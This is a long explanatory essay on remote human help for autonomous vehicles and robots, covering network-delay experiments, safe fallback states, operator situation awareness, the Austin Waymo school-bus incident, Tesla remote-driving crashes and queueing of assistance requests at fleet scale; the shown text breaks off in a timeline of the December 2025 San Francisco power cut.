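Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to steer a slalom between pylons, follow a winding road and park between other vehicles. Each driver did all three tasks with 0, 150 and 300 ms of delay added each way. The equipment added about 67 ms more in total. The table gives median results.

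| | No added delay | 150 ms each way | 300 ms each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in the slalom | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Speed on the winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Speed while parking | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

In the slalom, even the smaller delay slowed people down significantly, and with the larger one they left their lane more often. On the winding road they drove about as well with the smaller delay as with none. Delay made no significant difference to parking. Workload rose significantly with each increase in delay.

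Neumeier concluded that a round trip of less than 300 ms is good enough for skilled, trained operators to drive remotely. This limit covers both directions together, while the companies reported each direction separately. May Mobility's typical round trip is below the limit, Waymo's from its US centres is right at it, and the other known figures are above it. However, none of these companies drives its vehicles remotely.

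The experiment also doesn't support a word as strong as "dangerous". It compared speed, steering, lane keeping and workload among people who were not trained operators, and those measures don't show how long a delay makes serious crashes likely.

### Newer experiments

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 10 people steer a simulated robot with a joystick and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that participants were already working harder to get the same result. Only the commands were delayed, so these delays are comparable to round-trip delays, and they agree fairly well with Neumeier's limit.

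*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives in which software steered a vehicle along its lane using delayed camera images. The software was reliable with one-way delays of up to 150 ms but rarely finished the route with delays beyond 225 ms. A human operator might do better by slowing down or anticipating a bend.

People can drive with longer delays, though not well. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people drove a simulated car past hazards such as roadworks, a rolling obstacle and a faulty railway crossing. The total delay between turning the wheel and seeing the result was about 500 to 700 ms. With the longer delay, people reversed their steering more often and crashed 2.3 times as often, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere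 from 0.7 to 7.6. When the video was poor, they crashed about 0.28 times per drive even with the shorter delay. The course was deliberately difficult, but a taxi company could hardly accept a rate near that.

A real vehicle adds its own delays. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a remotely driven vehicle usually responded quickly to the steering wheel but sometimes took up to 750 ms, because of the network and the vehicle's steering system. The researchers judged it safe below 20 km/h, a speed at which it travels about four metres in 750 ms. Tesla sets a similar limit for remote driving, 10 mph (16 km/h).

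These results don't support a single delay limit for every vehicle. A delay that hardly affects parking can seriously impair slalom driving, and a faster vehicle travels farther during the same delay. Neumeier therefore proposed software that recommends a lower speed as the delay grows. He also measured German mobile networks from moving cars and found them good enough for remote driving in principle, but too variable to rely on at all times.

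### Why advice tolerates delay better than control

Suppose a remotely driven car drifts to the right. The operator sees the drift a quarter of a second late and steers left, and the car responds another quarter of a second later. By then it has drifted further, so the correction is too small and the operator adds more. When the car reaches the middle of the lane, the operator still sees it on the right and keeps steering left, so the car overshoots and the operator has to steer back to the right. With a long enough delay, the corrections can make the swerving worse.

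A car that receives remote advice corrects its own steering many times a second, so only the advice has to cross the network. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) says this arrangement reduces the effects of network delay to a minimum when operators draw a path for the vehicle to follow. Colley and colleagues similarly argue that delay is bearable in remote assistance because the vehicle keeps control of its speed and brakes.

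Advice must still be true when it arrives, so it suits questions about things that change slowly, and the vehicle has to handle the rest. "Pass the branch on the left" will be as good in ten seconds as it is now, but "Go now, there's a gap" may be wrong within one second.

The simplest protection against stale advice is an expiry time, which requires little more than a clock. May Mobility says its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. Zoox says its robotaxis would also reject guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the tactician had out-of-date images. As with the unseen power cable, this works only if the car can detect what has changed. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in January on wrong advice had asked about the same signals it would have needed to read to check that advice. Markey's office asks whether delay contributed to the mistake, but there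 is no public evidence that it did.

### Safe holding states

If a machine can reach a safe holding state by itself, the operator doesn't have to respond within seconds and can take as long as that state lasts. Voyager 1 stayed in such a state for five months while engineers worked on its memory.

As Trautmannsheimer and colleagues explain the standard SAE J3016, a road vehicle that drives itself without human backup has to reach a "minimal risk condition" before it switches off its automation. It stops safely but can't continue its trip without outside help. For example, if Motional's remote staff can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

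Getting to a safe place can require a lot of driving. Waymo says its cars can keep driving safely after losing their connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office points out that such plans assume the car can leave the road without advice. The criticism is fair, because a car is most likely to need help in places its designers didn't account for, where it may also misjudge where to stop.

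A "minimal" risk can also be large. Stopping in a freeway lane may be the least dangerous option for a car that can't reach the shoulder, but the car may still be in great danger there. Waymo has a tool for such cases that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph.

### When stopping isn't safe

A car that stops on a railway crossing has to leave before the next train arrives. Suppose the warning lights start 20 seconds before the train arrives and the car has to move 15 metres to clear the track. At Tesla's remote-driving limit of 10 mph, the move takes three to four seconds plus the time to get up to speed, which leaves the operator about 15 seconds to connect, understand the situation and get the car moving. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool, which the company designed for another purpose, the move takes 17 seconds and leaves the operator three seconds.

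The best protection here is a rule that the car must not enter a crossing until there is room for it on the far side. Designers can write that rule in advance, and the car can use a map to locate crossings. But it must still estimate whether the traffic ahead will leave enough room, and no rule about entering will help if the car breaks down on the track.

A car stopped in front of a fire engine may be safe itself, but it endangers the people waiting for the fire engine, so the time limit in the condition has to cover other people's safety as well as the car's. A holding state can also become unsafe without the car moving. A quiet side street is a sensible place to wait for advice until a fire engine turns onto the street. The car then has to detect the fire engine and find somewhere else to go, perhaps before anyone has answered its first request.

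A hovering drone uses power while it waits for help. Suppose it has four minutes of power left and needs 90 seconds to descend and land. Its operator has two and a half minutes to answer. After that the drone must land without an answer, even if the best spot it can find is a poor one. Designers can easily program the deadline, which is a simple subtraction, but it is much harder to make the drone choose a spot with no people, water or power lines.

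A lander has no holding state once its final descent begins, because it can hover only until its fuel runs out. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way between the Earth and the Moon, so a reply takes about 3.6 seconds even if the operator responds within one second. A lander descending at three metres per second, as Odysseus did, drops about 11 metres in that time. The Odysseus team used lunar orbit, the last holding state available, to gain time for its patch.

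During a landing on Mars, the signal delay rules out help from Earth. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend in February 2021, and its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so it was on the ground before anyone here could know that the descent had begun.

### Machines that keep themselves safe until someone helps

Zilberstein defines terms for stating what designers should aim for. A machine is semi-autonomous if it can operate by itself under some conditions but may need a person to achieve its goals. Such a machine is in a live state as long as it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and in a dead end when it can't reach the goal even with that help.

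The Mars rover Curiosity enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities. It keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for instructions. A rover that has drained its battery and can't recharge it can no longer be helped from Earth. This probably happened to the solar-powered rover Opportunity after a dust storm blocked its sunlight in 2018.

Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system strong if it plans with possible human actions in mind and "always maintains a safe state", and weak otherwise. That guarantee depends on what the designers assume about people. Zilberstein assumes that somebody will act eventually, but adds that a realistic model should allow for late answers and mistakes. A strong system would therefore override an instruction that leads to a dead end, and could take actions that give the person more time. The drone, for example, might fly to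 an empty field and hover low while it waits, so that it needs less time to land.

To build such a system, Zilberstein proposes planning for safety before planning for the goal. Often a machine can't work out a complete plan before it has to move, because there are too many situations to consider. He hypothesizes that a fairly small partial plan can often cover every situation that threatens the machine's safety, even if the plan doesn't yet reach the goal. The delivery vehicle at the fallen branch, for example, would always have its next possible stopping place planned, even without a plan for getting past the branch.

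The definition of a live state has a weakness, however, because it depends only on whether the machine can still finish its task. The car blocking the fire engine can still finish its trip, so it could count as strong while a house burned down unless designers made other people's safety part of the goal.

### The reasoning that has to stay on board

The main objection to the fallback argument is that a machine still has to deliberate until human help arrives. A car that pulls off a freeway has to compare possible stopping places, predict whether other drivers will let it across and change its plan if they don't. While it waits, it has to monitor the street for trains, fire engines and anything else that makes its position unsafe. When advice arrives, it has to check the advice against what has changed since it asked for help. If designers have to build all this into the car anyway, the human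 fallback moves some of the reasoning to people, but the car still needs to be able to reason on its own.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), supports the objection. According to its preface, machines such as self-driving cars and drones can't rely on continuous human supervision to resolve every unforeseen situation, so they need some ability to act independently.

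Defenders of the fallback can reply that staying safe is a narrower task than finishing the job. The delivery vehicle has only one destination, but it can stop at any of perhaps dozens of acceptable places. To stop, it doesn't have to identify what is blocking the road or determine whether it can legally cross the solid line. Designers can test stopping and waiting far more thoroughly than every possible errand. Some of the work needs no deliberation, such as checking whether a command has expired or the battery has reached its limit.

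Becoming safe and then waiting for help works completely for a mower, which only has to switch off its motor, and works well for a parked rover. It works only in part for a city car, because finding a safe place to stop in traffic takes nearly all the skills of ordinary driving, even if choosing the destination is easier. It fails for a lander, because the lander can become safe only by completing its whole task, which is to land.

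Ghallab and colleagues' proposal to leave deliberation to a person therefore works only where a simple reaction is enough to reach a safe holding state. Elsewhere, designers may be able to leave out reasoning about how to finish the task, but the machine still needs enough reasoning to stay safe until the person answers.

### Reasoning on board to save time

A rover can easily manage alone until help arrives, because it can usually stand still for days. Its designers are still under pressure to put reasoning on board when delays are long, because a rover that waits for instructions gets little done.

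The shorter of the two drives that Claude planned for Perseverance in December 2025 covered 210 metres in segments of about ten metres. If the rover had stopped after each segment to wait for an answer from Earth, the 21 waits would have taken 14 hours at the longest delay of 40 minutes. The other drive, of 246 metres, would have needed about 25 waits, or nearly 17 hours. These totals exclude the time people need to study each set of images and the hours when the rover has no contact with Earth.

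The early operation of Spirit and Opportunity came close to this. Perseverance could have stopped safely at any point on its route, but each stop for advice would have used up daylight it needed for driving.

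## Whether the remote person sees enough and decides rightly

If a machine can wait safely for ten minutes, a remote person has that long to think but can still decide wrongly, as the agent who advised the Waymo car at the Austin school bus did in January 2026.

To decide well, an operator needs a view of the scene, knowledge of what the machine has done and can do, and enough time to combine them. For the delivery vehicle at the fallen branch, the operator has to see far enough down the oncoming lane to spot approaching traffic. They also need to know, for example, that the vehicle can't climb a kerb. Otherwise they may see an empty pavement beside the branch and tell the vehicle to use it.

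### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley calls this kind of understanding situation awareness and divides it into three levels. A person first perceives the relevant things around them, then understands what they mean, and then predicts what will happen next. A driver approaching a stopped school bus has to see the red lights and stop arms, understand that children are getting on or off, and expect that one may run across the road. A driver who misses the lights will probably get the other two levels wrong too.

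Researchers often measure situation awareness by stopping a scene and asking people about it. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) had 10 people watch eight videos of motorways, A roads, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, they described in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers avoided fixed questions because these restrict what people report. A car's request for help may similarly narrow what an operator notices, since a question about a bus's lights draws attention away from a child on the pavement.

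Remote operators typically "drop in" on a scene they haven't been following, as *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes. They have to build their awareness from nothing, without a driver's physical sensations. But they may have information a driver lacks, such as data from the vehicle's advanced sensors and other vehicles in the fleet. Engineers can also replace some of the missing sensations. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitoring simulated ground and aerial vehicles wore a vest that vibrated to indicate where a hazard was.

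People who leave a task to automation become worse at taking it back, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They lose track of the situation within minutes and may lose their skill over months or years. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the first effect in 1995, using a navigation task that people could leave partly or wholly to an expert system. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had stopped working things out for themselves and were only watching.

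Waymo's agents are even further out of the loop, because they don't watch a car until it sends a request. Zoox said in its reply to Senator Markey that its tacticians monitor the fleet but get involved only when a car requests help.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about people who back up machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators in a control room supervise an automatic process. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

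1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to specify.
2. People keep the parts that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to monitor the automation.
3. When a person takes over, something unusual has probably happened, so the person needs more skill than the ordinary job would demand.
4. People acquire and keep such skill by using it often and seeing the results.
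5. Automation removes the ordinary work that gave them this practice and kept them informed about the current state of the process.

Conclusion: automation leaves people with the hardest cases and makes them less prepared to handle them.

Bainbridge also found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote agent for a robotaxi has a few seconds to get a feel for the situation.

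Her first two premises closely match the proposal by Ghallab and colleagues, in which the machine handles whatever its designers accounted for and a person handles the rest. If her argument is right, the two conditions of that proposal work against each other, because widening the machine's envelope reduces the number of requests and so gives the people who answer them less practice.

A large fleet weakens the argument, because its operators can share the requests from thousands of machines. A plant operator might see a particular fault once in a career, whereas Waymo's agents answer requests throughout their shifts. This helps less with rarer situations. Suppose a certain kind of school-bus question comes up once every 100,000 miles. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, the fleet would send 40 such questions a week. With 300 agents, each would get one about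 every seven or eight weeks. If better software then cut the questions by nine-tenths, each agent would get one about every 17 months.

The third premise is also weaker for remote assistance than for a chemical plant. A situation that is hard for a machine can be easy for a person, as with the household robot whose operator only had to point out the right object on a shelf. Reading the lights on a school bus takes no special skill, so an operator who misreads them more likely had a poor view, too little time or a lapse of attention. Bainbridge's argument applies better to remote driving, in which a person must control an unfamiliar vehicle in a place where its software has already failed.

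### How quickly people understand a traffic scene

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people need to take in a traffic scene. Thirty-four participants watched animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but this improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

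The study was about drivers who have to take back control of an automated car, but its participants watched the traffic on a monitor, much as a remote operator does. A real operator may do worse because of delayed or blurred video, or better because of experience.

Operators don't always need to understand the whole scene. An operator might take one second to tell whether a car's door is open. Judging whether the car can merge requires knowing the speeds of the vehicles around it, which took people longest to judge. Merging is therefore a bad decision to give an operator who has just started looking at the scene, even over a perfect network.

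Speed makes the operator's task harder. In the roadworks experiment by Colley and colleagues, cars were moving at about 120 km/h when they requested help, and the operator could see 200 metres ahead, a distance the car would cover in six seconds. Unless the car had slowed down, it would have passed everything in the first picture by the time the operator had worked out where the other vehicles were.

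Employers can add to the time pressure. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents' performance by "correctness and handling time", and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Companies have good reason to track time, since a slow answer can leave a car blocking traffic. But an agent who looks at a school bus for another five seconds gets a worse time score and usually no better correctness score, because the first impression is usually right.

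### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account of the Austin case on 3 March 2026. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no barrier in the middle, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

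1. A Waymo car with nobody on board, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars heading west then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car heading east passed the bus.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

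Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The car's first action was right. If it had ignored the agent, or if no agent had been free, it might have stayed put until the bus folded in its stop arms. The failure that led to the December 2025 recall was different because it came from the car's own software.

The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the car asked or why the agent answered "No". *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question. This is plausible because drivers normally stop for a bus with flashing lights, so a car passing a stopped bus is some evidence that its lights are off. The same traffic could have misled the agent. If the agent saw only a still image, the image might also have caught the lights between flashes, though the stop arms should have been visible.

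The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause or issued its planned safety recommendations. It is also investigating an incident two days later, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, but it doesn't mention a remote agent in its account of that incident.

Five human drivers made the same mistake on East Oltorf Street, so the case doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars break school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as people do. These comparisons cover different things,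 safety and legal violations, and neither separates the agents' mistakes from the software's.

### What a car can check when it is unsure

All seven companies that replied to Markey gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it is right about the kind of advice given there. Waymo wrote specifically that its car "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that the company validates this in every software release cycle. The Austin agent supplied a fact rather than a path, and the car used that fact to decide that the law allowed it to go.

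A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist in Waymo's example. If the agent says that a bus's signals are off, the car can still check that nobody is in front of it. Waymo said in its recall filing to NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But the car can't easily check whether the signals are off, because it asks the agent only when its own reading of them is in doubt. And a child about to run out from behind the bus may not be visible until the car is already passing.

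The car can still compare the agent's answer with its own evidence. As an invented example, suppose a car meets 1,000 buses and accurately estimates an 80 per cent chance that each one's signals are on. The signals are then on at 800 and off at 200. If agents are wrong once in 50 answers, they will answer "No" wrongly for 16 of the 800 and correctly for 196 of the 200. So 16 of the 212 "No" answers are wrong, or about 7.5 per cent. A "No" from an agent who is right 98 per cent of the time still leaves a substantial risk if the car had good reason to think the signals were on.

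Whether the car should then go depends on how bad each mistake would be. If passing a bus illegally is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for one needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1 per cent. A single answer from an agent can lower that chance from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent only if agents are wrong at most about once in 4,000 questions. Waymo hasn't published its agents' error rate.

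This calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the car's uncertainty. If low sun hides the lights from the car's cameras, an agent who sees the same images can't see them either.

A car that required so much certainty would sometimes wait behind a parked bus whose lights were off. Those waits cause problems, especially once traffic builds up behind the car. But most stops for children are short, so the car loses little by waiting through one. It also gets more evidence as the lights keep flashing and the arms stay out.

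Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The Austin case supports him. The car had a cautious response and a person available to advise it. Both are sensible safeguards, but they were combined in a way that let one piece of wrong advice override the car's caution.

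### Tesla's crashes during remote driving

Remote drivers have also made mistakes. Tesla has reported three crashes to NHTSA that happened while a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis.

| Date and place | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | The car wouldn't move forward. The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | The operator drove straight on from a stop and scraped a temporary barricade at a construction site. |
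| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | The operator was getting the car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. |

In both Austin crashes, an employee on board had asked for remote help and there were no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla's account of the January crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), mentions damage to the front-left fender and tyre but no injuries. The Houston crash also caused only minor damage and was the first for which Tesla recorded the driver as remote, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

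In all three cases, the machine got help, the connection worked well enough to drive, and the car carried out the operator's commands. The failure was in what the operator saw or did. Someone in the driver's seat might also have missed a stump hidden in grass, but would have felt the car tilt as it left the road. The fence and the barricade should have been easier to see. In Austin, the employee in the car probably had a better view than the person steering, who had only the video.

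Three crashes can't show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its operators drive. Three would be dreadful if operators had taken over 30 times, but might be better than sending someone to fetch the car if they had taken over 30,000 times. Tesla's crash reports leave out the interventions that went well, so Electrek's point that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision would be true however safe remote driving was. The reports do support Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving, since the same mistakes at 30 mph could have injured someone.

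### Operators of search robots

Operators do much better when they know their machines well and follow them throughout a task. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors.

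The first four missions, which the researchers analysed afterwards, were hour-long runs in caves. Operators steered the robots directly for less than nine minutes in total, mostly to send them to unexplored areas. The other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course with tunnels, stairs and dead ends. In six of these, an operator could direct the three or four robots in any way, while in the other six the robots explored by themselves.

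| Six missions of each kind | With an operator directing | Robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to an operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submitting a report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Teams with an operator found 11 per cent more objects and covered 11 per cent more ground than autonomous teams. They also went longer between safety-related events, such as a robot falling over or getting dangerously close to a person. The operators mostly gave the robots priorities and tasks, and steered them for only about two minutes per mission. In one autonomous run, the robots got stuck at a narrow gap that an operator got them through in the matching run. On easier courses, both did about equally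 well.

Both kinds of team relied on a person to check what the robots had found, because the robots' detectors gave many false alarms. Operators who also directed the robots took longer to make these checks and reported a higher workload. Directing the robots seems to have improved exploration but delayed the checks, which could matter if one of the objects were a real survivor.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of an operator somewhat. When the robots explored alone, the rules allowed operators to confirm a find but not to correct its position or label, even when the images gave them enough information to do so. The study also had only two operators, and each ran the directed mission first. Both had taken part in about 100 earlier missions, so the results show what experts can do when they stay with a task. They are weaker evidence of what a remote agent can do after seeing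 a street for a few seconds.

Operators can also cause failures. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. A well-known example is the June 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots had to do jobs such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The organisers deliberately interrupted the operators' connection to the robots. Several robots fell.

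Christopher Atkeson, who competed on a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the competition with colleagues from several teams. They concluded that operator errors were the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance, although operators were also responsible for much of what went well. The operators were skilled and had practised for months, but they were tired and short of time, and a two-legged robot can fall if its operator leaves out one step of a procedure. Atkeson's team got through both days without a fall. Its software could stop the robot when it detected a likely fall, which gave the operators a chance to recover from a mistake.

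### Ways to get better answers

The easiest remedy is probably to improve the questions the car sends. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The car could send the two questions separately. It could also require the agent to confirm something visible before the car moves, such as that the stop arms are folded in, and offer "I can't tell" as an answer. An agent who doesn't look properly would then be more likely to keep the car waiting than to send it past the bus. The request should also include why the car stopped, because an agent who knows that the car has detected a stop arm will look for one.

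Designers can also have the agent give advice in a form that the car can verify. For example, the agent could mark the folded stop arm on the image, and the car could examine that part again. The agent could instead give a conditional instruction, such as "go once the arms fold in", which leaves the final check to the car. A radio signal from the bus would be better because it wouldn't depend on what the car or the agent could see, but it would require equipment on every bus and would solve the problem only for buses.

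Training helps remote drivers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that braking too late and too hard was among their most frequent problems. Drivers with less than 200 km of experience also had trouble controlling their acceleration, especially in cities. As the remote drivers gained experience, the safety drivers in the vehicles had to intervene much less often. Tesla's operators may gain this experience slowly if remote driving is as rare as the company says.

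Waymo trains its remote assistance agents with recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months, according to its reply to Markey. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain. That makes sense if the agent was careless, but if the question was ambiguous or the image was poor, the next agent may make the same mistake. Aurora describes a better approach, in which it investigates how an error occurred and may then change its tools or procedures. May Mobility turns requests that its agents could have handled better into training simulations.

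Simulations can also supply the practice that Bainbridge thought automation would take away, though she warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Companies could mix recorded requests, for which the right answers are known, into an agent's ordinary work, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. Agents would then see rare situations more often, and the company would learn how often agents get them wrong. The company would have to make sure that a test never delayed a real request.

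The most obvious remedy, a second opinion, may help less than one would expect. If two agents each make a mistake once in 100 answers, independently of each other, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. But if half of those mistakes come from misleading images that would fool anybody, both will be wrong about once in 200 answers, so the second agent only halves the error rate. Showing the second agent a different camera view would help more than showing the same one again.

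A company could save effort by requiring a second opinion only for answers that make a car less cautious. One agent could tell a car to stay behind a school bus, but a second would have to agree before the car could pass it. Each request that needed a second opinion would still occupy two people, and the car would have to wait for the slower of them.

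## Whether enough people are free when many machines ask at once

A company can ask for second opinions only if it has spare operators. It usually does, because each machine needs help rarely and briefly. But a power cut or a storm can make hundreds of machines request help within the same hour.

### How many machines one person can serve

Suppose a delivery vehicle works for 20 minutes on average before it needs help, and its operator then spends one minute on it. In those 20 minutes the operator can help 20 other vehicles, so one person can look after 21. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

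fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. The formula follows from the share of the operator's time that each machine takes up. Here each vehicle takes one minute in every 21, so 21 vehicles take up all of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich write "interaction effort" instead of interaction time, because most of the work is mental and hard to time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure the fan-out and how long robots stay active, then use the equation in reverse to calculate the effort.

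A remote driver has to attend to the car constantly, so the neglect time is almost zero and the fan-out is about 1. An agent who only gives advice, and spends 30 seconds on each request from cars that ask once per hour of driving, could in theory serve 121 of them. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to prefer advising cars over driving them remotely.

The formula has several limits, most of which Olsen and Goodrich point out. Halving a robot's speed may double its neglect time, which raises the fan-out without getting more work done. Robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. People who don't trust a robot step in before it needs them, which shortens the neglect time. Interaction also takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to choose which one to help and then work out what is going on around it. Olsen and Goodrich think this last task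 is probably the biggest limit on fan-out. Waymo's software chooses the car for its agents, but they still have to work out what is happening on a new street each time.

The formula also assumes that the machines need help one at a time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) describes this as an ideal condition, in which the operator goes from one robot to the next and false alarms don't count. An operator with 21 delivery vehicles has no idle time, so if two of them request help in the same minute, one has to wait and the operator has no chance to catch up.

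### Why waits grow so quickly

To work out how many people a fleet needs, engineers calculate the offered load:

offered load = requests per hour × hours per request

If 108 requests arrive in an hour and each takes 30 seconds, they add up to 54 minutes of work, a load of 0.9. One agent could handle them and would be busy 90 per cent of the time. But requests arrive at irregular intervals, and an agent can't use a quiet five minutes to answer requests that haven't arrived yet, so when several later arrive close together, some have to queue.

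The table shows how long requests wait on average before an agent starts on them, if they arrive at random and each takes an agent 30 seconds on average. It uses a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges.

| Share of time agents are busy | Wait with one agent | Wait with a pool of 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Practically none |
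| 90% | 4.5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |
| 99% | About 50 minutes | About 40 seconds |

Raising the share of time a single agent is busy from 90 to 99 per cent adds a tenth to the work but makes the wait 11 times as long. A large pool copes much better, because when one agent has a cluster of requests, others are free. But Waymo's pool is effectively smaller than its headcount, because agents may answer only the kinds of question they are certified for.

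Even with a large pool of agents, once the load exceeds their number, the queue grows until the surge ends or the waiting machines stop sending new requests.

### An example at Waymo's scale

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The 70 include the senior team that deals with collisions and police. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo keeps its request rates confidential, so the rates below are invented.

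Suppose each vehicle makes one request per hour and each request takes 30 seconds. The fleet then makes 3,000 requests an hour, which keeps an average of 25 of the 70 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents will rarely differ from that average by more than 10, and all 70 will practically never be busy at once.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail in one city where 1,000 of the vehicles are driving. Each makes one request for every five minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer.

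1. At first the 1,000 cars make 12,000 requests an hour and the other 2,000 vehicles make 2,000, for a total of 14,000.
2. Each agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so 70 agents can answer 8,400. A queue builds up.
3. A waiting car makes no new requests. If each request takes W minutes from start to finish, a car in the city drives for five minutes, stands for W minutes and then repeats the cycle, so it makes 60/(5 + W) requests an hour. A vehicle elsewhere makes 60/(60 + W), assuming that it also waits for its answer.
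4. The queue stops growing when the fleet makes only as many requests as the agents can answer: 1,000 × 60/(5 + W) + 2,000 × 60/(60 + W) = 8,400.
5. This gives a W of about 4.2 minutes, including the 30 seconds an agent spends on the request.
6. Each car in the city then stands for 4.2 minutes out of every 9.2, so at any moment about 456 of the 1,000 are standing.

The queue stays at this length only because nearly half the cars in the city have stopped. About 130 vehicles in other cities, where the traffic lights work, are also waiting because they share the same agents.

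On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, so a slow answer matters little. An event like this one raises the number of requests and makes the cars depend on the answers.

### San Francisco on 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

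| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights had gone dark. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. |
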